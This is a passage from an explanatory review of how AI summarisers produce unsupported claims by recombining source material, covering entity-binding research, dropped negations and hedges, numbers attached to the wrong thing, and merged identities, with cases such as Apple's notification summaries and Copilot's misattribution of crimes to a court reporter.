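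*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) gives experimental evidence that models combine sentences. The researchers gave a summariser different parts of an article and measured how likely it was to produce its next word. In 16.7% of cases from one news dataset and 6.0% from another, the word was at least 50 percentage points more likely with a pair of sentences than with any single one. Many of these cases came from the start of a summary, where the model was still choosing a topic, so not all of them were fusion in the usual sense. The researchers didn't measure whether the resulting statements were true.

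### How models keep track of what belongs to whom

To report that Alder sued and Birch defended, a model has to represent which name goes with which role, which researchers call binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies binding with short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok.

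A language model represents each word internally as a list of numbers, or vector. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a kind of tag to these vectors, with the same tag number for things that belong together. For a person e and a country a in pair number k, the representations are:

- person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)
- country: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the person or country itself, and the b terms are the tags. To find Bob's country, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

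The researchers tested this by swapping the two countries' tags inside LLaMA-30B, a 2023 Meta model, without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 0% and 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the people's tags, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. In a related test on a smaller model, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two countries, when two tags were too similar.

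This is strong evidence that the tags control the pairing, and that a swap can arise inside a model that has received the right text. But the researchers caused these swaps deliberately, so the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary swaps happen because tags get mixed up. The same paper also describes a question-answering task in which the model used a different method.

Longer lists make binding harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They found that models combine three ways of answering a question like "What does Ann love?":

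- The positional mechanism finds Ann's place in the list and retrieves the food at that place.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Ann" to find the food that goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to "pie".

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers ran a model on two different lists and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. They arranged the lists so that each one would then lead to a different answer. With 20 people in the list, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring places in the list.

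Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the behaviour in a formula that gives each place i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

The three mechanisms point to places i_P, i_L and i_R, and the w terms are their weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greatest for places around the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore support one exact place, while the positional mechanism also gives some support to its neighbours. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, compared with 0.44 for a formula that used only the exact position.

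If the two more precise mechanisms weaken, the model becomes more likely to choose a neighbour's attribute. In one model, adding filler sentences between the list items weakened the lexical mechanism and further blurred the positional one. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of long texts, but they didn't test this directly. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CodeLlama-13B. After an intervention disrupted how the model tracked objects in boxes, about 80% of its errors named an object one position away from the right one.

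Ravulapalli and colleagues come closer to explaining ordinary errors, because they examined mistakes that models made without any interference. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct action word from a model's internal state. On trials that the model got wrong, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed actions at random. So in some failures, the model had information about the correct pairing but didn't use it in its answer.

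They then pushed the internal state towards the action the probe had found, without telling the system the right answer. In a version of the task with six pairs, this raised accuracy on all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pushing in a random direction corrected fewer errors. The method also made some correct answers wrong, and it was much less effective on four other small models when the researchers kept its settings fixed.

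All these binding experiments used artificial lists or short templates, mostly with single-word answers. The model that wrote the FEHA answer had to read ordinary prose and write several sentences, so applying the results to it is an inference. Researchers could in principle test this directly, because four of the six models that Niu and colleagues used have publicly available weights. They could look inside those models for the correct pairing at the point where a model wrote a swapped claim.

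## Dropped negations, hedges and conditions

A summary can give both companies their correct roles and still be wrong because it drops a small word. In "The court did not order Birch to pay", "not" changes the meaning of the words it governs. "May", "if", "some" and "according to" do the same. Linguists use the term "scope" for the part of a sentence that such an expression affects.

Moving "not" changes its scope, and so changes the claim:

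| Claim | Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "The court did not order Birch to pay" | not(order(Birch pays)) | The court made no such order |
| "The court ordered Birch not to pay" | order(not(Birch pays)) | The court forbade payment |
| "The court ordered Birch to pay" | order(Birch pays) | The court required payment |

All three claims have the same content words (court, order, Birch and pay), but the source supports only the first.

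Any unsupported claim that a model makes only by deleting words from the source is a recombination error, even if the deleted word is a content word such as "possibly" or "suggest".

### Reversal and strengthening

Dropping "not" reverses a statement, so the source contradicts the result. Dropping "may" or "if" makes the statement stronger than the source supports, though the source doesn't rule it out.

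Some more invented sentences about Birch show how strengthening works:

| Source sentence | Strengthened claim |
|---|---|
| "Birch may sell its factory" | "Birch will sell its factory" |
| "Birch will sell its factory if sales fall" | "Birch will sell its factory" |
| "Some Birch factories lost money" | "Birch factories lost money" |
| "According to Alder, Birch hid its losses" | "Birch hid its losses" |

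The first claim adds "will", which doesn't count because it is a grammatical word. The last claim presents an accusation by Birch's opponent as fact.

Studies that count only contradictions miss claims that a summary makes stronger than the source does, but some evaluators now check for these directly. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist with items on whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" and "suggests", and whether it presents a conditional claim as certain.

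### When leaving something out is legitimate

A summary that leaves out a detail is still supported if the remaining claim follows from the source. "Alder sued Birch" follows from "Alder sued Birch for $5 million", so a summary can drop the amount.

Removing a detail from a positive statement usually makes it weaker and therefore safe, but removing one from a negated statement can make it stronger. Suppose a source reads "The court did not order Birch to pay $5 million". "The court did not order Birch to pay" doesn't follow, because the court might have ordered a smaller payment. The word "first" can have the same effect as "not", which is why the SpaceX summary in the Japanese dataset was wrong when it omitted "from within the United States".

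Some hedges are only habits of speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions. Summarising mainly removed conversational hedges, which left the more formal expressions of uncertainty relatively prominent. Dropping "sort of" may do no harm, but "I think" is sometimes the only sign that a speaker is guessing, so a list of hedge words isn't enough to decide which ones a summary may drop.

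### Reversed facts in clinical notes

Reversing a statement's meaning is especially dangerous in medicine. Wael Salloum, the co-founder of a clinical AI company, told MDedge, a medical news site, about patients with drug allergies whose summaries said "no known drug allergies". In this case the model added a "no" instead of dropping one.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted such errors separately. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

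The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%:

| Type | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Fabrication: information that is not in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation: the note negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual: the note mixes unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality: the note guesses at a cause | 20 |

Negations made up about 30% of the hallucinations, or 0.43% of all sentences, which is roughly one for every eight notes. Besides dropped "nots", the category includes facts that were negated by adding "no" or by using new words.

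Across all four types, the doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues considered negations the most concerning type. Negations contradicted what the doctor and patient had said, and most appeared in the plan section, which often contains instructions for patients or other staff.

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over good and bad setups. In one experiment, the model first split the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while an experiment without that step produced nine. A later prompt told the model to include all important negations, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. But other instructions changed at the same time, and the numbers are too small to attribute the drop to that one.

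All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested. Their overall rate is also the lowest that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives for earlier research, in a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. In one of the experiments, clinicians also wrote notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

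Newer models still have trouble with negation in simpler tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, much like asking for a city in France and then for a city not in France. A model that answers the first prompt correctly should give a different answer to the second. Models often repeated themselves, and changed only 28.9% to 62.6% of their correct answers. They were more likely to repeat an answer if it was also the one they generally favoured in negated prompts. The task doesn't involve summarising, so it can't tell us how often models reverse a source, but it does suggest that a "not" can have too little influence on what a model writes. (Negation also disrupts LLM judges, according to *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025).)

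### Overstated findings in summaries of research

Scientific papers are full of limits on what the results show, such as the dose, the length of the trial and the kind of patient. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether these limits survive in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it did at least one of the following:

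- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more, and for most models, telling them not to introduce inaccuracies made matters worse:

| Model | Summaries with a generalized conclusion, simple prompt | The same, with a prompt asking for accuracy |
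|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The researchers also had some of the models summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other doctors, so the gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press releases.

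These figures measure how often a summary goes further than its source. Some of the broader conclusions may well be true, and many use words that aren't in the source. In one abstract, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It dropped the dose and the duration, but also added "effective" and "safe", which aren't in the abstract's conclusion. Changing "dulaglutide was superior to placebo" to "dulaglutide is superior to placebo" would be a clearer example of broadening a claim without new words, because "was" and "is" are forms of the same verb.

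*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks specifically at certainty. In one example, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease.

To measure such changes, the researchers asked models to paraphrase single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for other readers. They then had GPT-5.4-mini pick the more certain version of each sentence, without labeling the original. Its choices matched the average human judgment better than a typical annotator's did. But the annotators often disagreed (their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so many of the smaller shifts are debatable.

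Even in plain paraphrases of scientific findings, five widely used models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of sentences. Most of the models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models had the problem too, though not always in the same direction:

| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Science rewritten as news: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
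|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Only some of these changes are recombination errors. Belem and colleagues read the news versions and found that two of the models had dropped hedges and also added stronger verbs, such as "discovered". They didn't separate deletions from substitutions.

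Rates were lower when the models worked from complete research abstracts. Of the claims the researchers could match, 15% to 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers haven't yet validated this version of their method against human judgements.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This could matter if one model summarises a report and another then summarises the summary.

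There is no dependable remedy yet. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid hallucinations and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy had made the problem worse. The two studies also found opposite effects for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased certainty changes in the other. They tested different models and measured different things, so both results could be right. Asking another model to check the summary may not help much either, since *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that models acting as verifiers often accept overstated claims.

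The harm done by a missing qualifier also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research conclusions in three forms: a bare generalisation, a past-tense version and a hedged one. Laypeople took bare generalisations such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to be broader and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore see no harm in a shortened conclusion that a patient would take as a guarantee.

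Hedges are also becoming rarer in some source papers. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after LLMs arrived, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. The timing is consistent with models removing hedges when they help write papers, but the study compares two periods and can't prove the cause.

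### "Netanyahu arrested"

In late 2024, Apple introduced an iPhone feature that condensed several notifications into one. The BBC reported in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (2024) that on 21 November the feature grouped three New York Times stories into an alert that began "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC had only a screenshot, which it couldn't verify, and the New York Times declined to comment.

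The International Criminal Court had issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, his former defence minister Yoav Gallant and a Hamas commander, according to Semafor's *ICC issues arrest warrants for Israel and Hamas leaders* (2024). Nobody had arrested Netanyahu. The newspaper's live page was headlined *I.C.C. Issues Arrest Warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant* (2024), but Apple's software worked from the newspaper's phone alert, which may have had different wording.

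If the alert matched the headline, "Netanyahu arrested" is a recombination error, at least for a program that treats the noun and the verb "arrest" as the same word. The important word it drops is "warrants". A warrant authorises an arrest that may never happen, so the word limits the claim much as "may" does, even though it is an ordinary noun. This is a case of strengthening, because the headline leaves open whether an arrest followed.

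In December, BBC readers received another summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Apple promised in January 2025 to make the role of AI clearer, but the criticism continued. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*).

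MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that the news summaries returned that July in a test version of iOS 26, in italics and labeled as written by Apple's AI. Apple said it had improved the feature. But AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that users who turned it on for news saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines."

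## Numbers attached to the wrong thing

In "Alder sued Birch for $2 million", both companies have the right roles, but the number belongs to Alder's costs. A number means little until a reader knows what it refers to, so it helps to treat it as a record with four parts:

(value, unit, what it measures, time or group it applies to)

The invented source has two such records for money:

- (5, million dollars, amount sought, Alder's lawsuit)
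- (2, million dollars, costs paid, Alder)

The false claim puts the second record's value into the first record.

A mistake in any of the other three parts can leave the digits intact. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found examples of each kind when they asked AI models about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission:

| Wrong part | What the model reported | What the filings support |
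|---|---|---|
| Unit | "$0.54 million" for a JPMorgan pay item | $542 |
| What it measures | 4,892 as Exxon Mobil's current debt | 4,955 (4,892 is only the long-term debt due within a year) |
| Time | 7,832 as Microsoft's long-term debt falling due, at the end of fiscal 2026 | 9,227 (7,832 is from a first-quarter report) |
| Group | 256 Take-Two shares as the holding of the whole Point72 group | 2,854,645 (256 is one member firm's holding) |

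### Two errors that a number search misses

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is a test set of news summaries into which people deliberately introduced one error each. In one summary, an annotator changed the value of a drug haul from more than $105 million to $250 million. The number 250 appears in the news story, Meilhan's *French customs officers carry out record cocaine seizure in Caribbean*, but it refers to the nearly 250 kilograms that officers had seized from another vessel the previous November.

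- Source: (105, million dollars, value, new haul)
- Source: (250, kilograms, weight, November haul)
- Edited summary: (250, million dollars, value, new haul)

The value 250 has kept none of the other three parts of its record.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reprints the other example, a real model's answer from RAGTruth. Quartiles are the three points that divide ordered data into four equal parts. According to the retrieved passage, the third quartile "splits lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data". The model wrote that it splits "the highest 75%". The figure 75% is in the passage, but the model attached it to the wrong group. That phrase would fit the first quartile, which has 25% of the data below it and 75% above.

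A simple check that looks up each number in the source passes both errors, because 250 and 75 both appear there. A stricter version looks up the whole expression, including the unit. This catches "$250 million", which isn't in the news story, but still passes "75%". (Because the whole expression isn't in the story, "$250 million" is a recombination error only if a program counts "250" and "million" as separate words.) *VERITYGATE* (2026), a framework for checking text that models write from structured data, still uses this type of check. Its "number binding" step tests whether the exact number string occurs in the data.

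### How many wrong versions can pass

Suppose a source gives these revenues:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 million | $50 million |
| Birch | $30 million | $60 million |

A summary that reports all four figures has four slots to fill. There are four choices for the first slot, three for the second, two for the third and one for the last, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments. Only one is right. In general, if k distinct numbers fill k slots, with each number used once, the number of wrong complete assignments is

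k! − 1

When a source gives a different number for each of several things, a summary can swap the numbers among them. There is 1 wrong arrangement for two numbers, 23 for four and 3,628,799 for ten. All of them pass a check that each number appears in the source. In 9 of the 23 wrong arrangements of four numbers, every number is attached to the wrong thing.

If a summary may also repeat numbers, 4⁴ − 1 = 255 wrong versions pass. Checking units reduces the total only when the units differ. With two dollar amounts and two percentages, each used once, 2! × 2! − 1 = 3 wrong versions still pass.

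These counts of possible errors don't measure how likely a model is to make one. Some mistakes, such as reading the wrong row of the right table, are probably much more common than others. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) lists that mistake among the failures seen in answers about financial documents.

A model can also fill in a value that the source doesn't give. *LAVA* (2026), a framework for auditing financial documents, includes an example in which the source gave an end date but no start date, and the model used the payment date as the start date.

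### Numbers in news summaries

A news story often mentions an earlier event for comparison, and a summariser can confuse the numbers from the two events. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe an article about a volcanic eruption that also mentioned a 2014 eruption that killed more than a dozen people. The summary reported at least 11 deaths in the new eruption. The researchers connect this figure to the 2014 death toll, though the summary also changed the number.

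HERMAN is a checker built to catch quantities attached to the wrong thing. Its training data included summaries of BBC articles in which some quantities had been replaced with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. HERMAN correctly distinguished original summaries from altered ones about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But a checker could have scored well on this data by learning the opposite of what it should, that a number found in the article is suspicious. Each original summary was the article's introductory sentence, which the dataset stores separately from the rest. About 55% of these summaries contained a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set had one that also appeared in the remaining text. The replacement quantities, however, always came from the article.

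Zhao and colleagues used HERMAN to choose among candidate summaries of the same article. In one case, the article reported that a tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. One candidate described car insurance premiums as rising "by 9%", and another described them as rising "by 9.5%". HERMAN ranked the second higher, and all three volunteers in a small test judged it more faithful. But 9.5% is the new tax rate, not the increase in premiums. Both HERMAN and the volunteers seem to have favored the 9.5% claim because that number appeared in the article.

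Some definitions exclude such errors. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022) uses "quantity hallucination" for values that appear in the summary but not in the input, which would exclude both "by 9.5%" and "highest 75%".

### Numbers in text written from tables

Sports results are a convenient test for programs that turn tables into prose, because they contain many numbers and people can check them. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three annotators mark the errors in 21 basketball stories written by three programs dating from 2017 to 2020. They found 418 errors, about 20 per story, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names.

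Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, counted 474 number errors in a larger set of 60 stories, but not all of them were figures attached to the wrong thing. Some programs had copied a figure incorrectly, and others had miscalculated one, such as a half-time score they had to add up from the quarters. Both kinds of error were common, but the researchers give no separate totals. They also checked the stories against what actually happened, not just against the data the programs had received.

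The count of wrong numbers also leaves out some numbers attached to the wrong thing. Suppose a story credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those are Solomon Hill's figures and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could correct either two numbers or one name. Thomson and Reiter asked annotators to make the fewest corrections, so this counts as one name error rather than two number errors.

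### Results from 2026

Current models copy numbers very accurately, but they still attach some of them to the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues tested three models on 540 questions about a fixed collection of 2,163 documents. For each claim i, they recorded two verdicts:

- V_i = 1 if the digits and any arithmetic match the cited source, and 0 otherwise.
- B_i = 1 if the number refers to what the claim says it does, and 0 otherwise.

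They call a claim with V_i = 1 and B_i = 0 a "right number, wrong account" error. Over N claims, the rate of such errors is

(1 ÷ N) × Σ V_i(1 − B_i)

| Model | Digits and arithmetic match | Number refers to the right thing | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

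These errors made up 68% to 82% of the claims that failed at least one of the researchers' tests. The category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as well as misplaced numbers. Without the arithmetic cases, the share is 54% to 72%.

Questions about the total holdings of a group of investment firms were the hardest. Fewer than half of the models' numbers referred to the right thing, and a common mistake was to report one firm's holding as the group's total. This result comes from only nine groups. The search step also missed some of the passages the models needed, so misreading doesn't explain all the errors in the study.

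Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The source here is the result files that the agent saved. Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and found 53 unsupported. Of those, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else. For example, one paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the baseline's score.

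Searching for the number alone was almost useless here because it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The files were so large that it also accepted 88% of numbers the researchers had deliberately made wrong. An invented number would therefore often match something by chance, and some of the 47 may be such matches. One paper gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the matching entry was a time of 1.57 seconds.

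### Comparing whole records

A better check has to compare all four parts of a record:

1. Find each number in the claim and work out its unit, what it measures, and the time or group it applies to.
2. Find the source record that measures the same thing for the same time or group.
3. Convert both numbers to the same unit and precision.
4. Compare the values.

The second step is to search the source for what the number measures rather than the number itself. For the quartile answer, "75%" does appear in the source, but a search for the share of data above the third quartile finds 25%, which shows the error.

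Extracting the records is the difficult part. Thomson and Reiter tested an automatic metric that extracts records from a story and compares them with the table. It found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. One reason is that the table and the story can express the same fact differently. For instance, the tables listed points per quarter, while the stories often gave points per half.

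Their 2021 competition produced better results, but not from the entry most like the four steps. That system, from the research institute Eurecom, turned each claim into a full query to the game data and found 20.5% of the number errors. The best fully automatic system found 77.7%, and three-quarters of the numbers it flagged were wrong. It wrote out facts from the data, including some that had to be calculated, as simple sentences, and then used a trained language model to compare them with the story. Yet every automatic system missed a sentence that credited Buddy Hield with Eric Gordon's statistics.

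Part of the record may also be far from the number, in a table header, caption or footnote, or missing from the document. In the US filings that list investment firms' holdings, dollar values are in thousands if the firm filed before 3 January 2023 and in single dollars if it filed later. Zhu and colleagues had to build this rule into their scoring program.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues avoided full extraction by comparing the words around each number. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words that label a matching number in the files, the score is

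|C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The score is a fraction whose numerator counts the words that two sets share and whose denominator lowers the score when either set is long. A sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 scored 0.38 against an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That number appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12.

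To guard against coincidental matches, the program also repeated the search with slightly altered numbers and approved the original only if it scored higher than all of them. It approved 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it also approved only about a third of the supported numbers in new papers. Sentences with several numbers were a common problem because the extra words weakened the match. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the supported numbers but also 19 of the unsupported ones.

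Extraction errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their scoring program, such as misreading dates written in ordinary prose. Fixing them raised the share of Claude's numbers scored as referring to the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8%, though its answers had not changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample and found that about 20% of the numbers the program had failed on this test were correct and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong.

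## Merged entities, and true sentences that add up to a false account

A summary can attach a whole set of facts to the wrong company, not just a single number. It merges two companies when it presents facts about both as facts about one. It can merge two people or two events in the same way.

Suppose a search for "Alder" returns the invented report about Alder Ltd's lawsuit, along with a second document about an unrelated firm:

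> Alder Inc pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022.

A model could write "Alder, which pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022, sued Birch for $5 million". All the content words are in the two documents, and nobody has swapped roles, but the documents describe no such company. The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let F(x) mean that x is called Alder and pleaded guilty to fraud, and let S(x) mean that x is called Alder and sued Birch. The documents support

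∃x F(x) and ∃x S(x)

where ∃x means "there is an x such that". The model's sentence makes a stronger claim:

∃x (F(x) and S(x))

This doesn't follow, because the two companies called Alder may be different ones.

Pronouns can also cause a merge. Zhang and colleagues, who studied extractive summaries, give the example "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The sentence "He eats an apple" is true if "he" is John. If a summary places it directly after "Jack eats an orange", readers will think Jack ate both.

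Retrieval increases the risk. A single article usually makes clear who it is about, but a search for a name can return pages about everyone who has it. Many search systems also cut pages into short passages. News stories tend to give a person's full name once and then use only the surname, so a passage from the middle may not show which Smith or MacIsaac it is about.

### Biographies of people who share a name

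Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested how models handle names shared by different people or things. They took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles for each shared name, 4.6 on average. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia and had a model write a biography from them. The prompt told the model to use only these passages and warned that some might be irrelevant.

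The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which could help the models tell people apart. Even so, Llama-13b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936, but the Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was known for American football. Another biography began with the historian John Hemming and then gave him the education of two other men with the same name.

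Both biographies get a perfect FActScore because the method checks each atomic fact separately. "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" is true of one Dick Hanley, and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of the other. Citation checks have the same weakness, because each half of the sentence can cite a page that supports it.

Chiang and Lee therefore proposed a modified score, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"):

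1. Split the biography into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Match each group to the one person whose Wikipedia page fits it best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that page alone.

If A is the full list of facts, A_i is group i and C_i is the page matched to that group, then

D-FActScore = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ_i (number of facts in A_i that C_i supports)

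FActScore uses the same formula but accepts support from any page. Suppose a text about "Alder" contains four facts, three of them true of Alder Ltd and one true only of Alder Inc. Its FActScore is 4/4, or 100%, and its D-FActScore is 3/4, or 75%. The Hemming biography had a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

Three annotators applied both scores to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models:

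| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see per text | People the text actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns explain much of the difference. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it found. Llama almost always wrote what looked like one biography, although the facts in it came from 1.7 people on average.

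The two scores also rank Llama and Tulu differently. Llama has the higher FActScore, which Chiang and Lee attribute to its copying sentences from the passages. Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between different people. A model that copies the source's wording closely can therefore look more reliable than it is.

A larger model helped only a little. In a version of the test that GPT-3.5 scored automatically, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion one by 0.4 or 2.4 points, depending on the examples in the prompt. The automatic scores were up to 8 points higher than the human ones. When a biography covered only one of several possible people, that person had the most page views in just 45% to 55% of cases, so the models weren't simply defaulting to the most famous person.

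All five models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are historical. The gap between the two scores also only approximates the number of recombination errors, because the annotators checked facts against full Wikipedia pages rather than the five passages and accepted paraphrases.

D-FActScore treats all facts as equally important, so a biography with 19 correct facts and a criminal conviction that belongs to someone else scores 95%. It also depends on having one page per person. On the open web, a checker first has to work out which pages are about the same person, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that this can be difficult when the pages contain few identifying details.

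Another approach is to intervene while the model is writing. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that begins "Former goalkeeper". The model's top-ranked next word was "Jeremy", but the source supported "Nicky". The paper's checker scores how well the source supports the unfinished sentence with each possible next word, and makes poorly supported words less likely. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarised BBC articles with this method, a separate checker accepted 87.0% of its sentences, up from 81.5%. These figures cover all kinds of unsupported statements, so the effect on wrong names alone is unknown.

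### A reporter and a musician

In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions belonged to defendants in trials that Bernklau had covered.

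He didn't share a name with the defendants. What connected them was that he had written about their trials. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) traces the error to his bylines, the lines that name an article's author. The relations in a court report look like this:

- wrote(Bernklau, report)
- describes(report, defendant)
- accused(defendant)

Copilot's answer amounted to accused(Bernklau), which treats the author and the subject as the same person.

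The wording of the answers fits this explanation. One was about "a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau". In a video transcript on the platform alugha, Bernklau reads out another about a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker with his name. German newspapers often withhold defendants' names and identify them by age and place instead. The byline may then be the only full name on the page, which would make it easy to attach to the crime.

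If Copilot used such a report, the answers could be recombination errors, since the name and the accusation would both be on the page. This explanation is likely but not certain, because heise online doesn't reproduce the original court reports and a chatbot can also draw on its training data.

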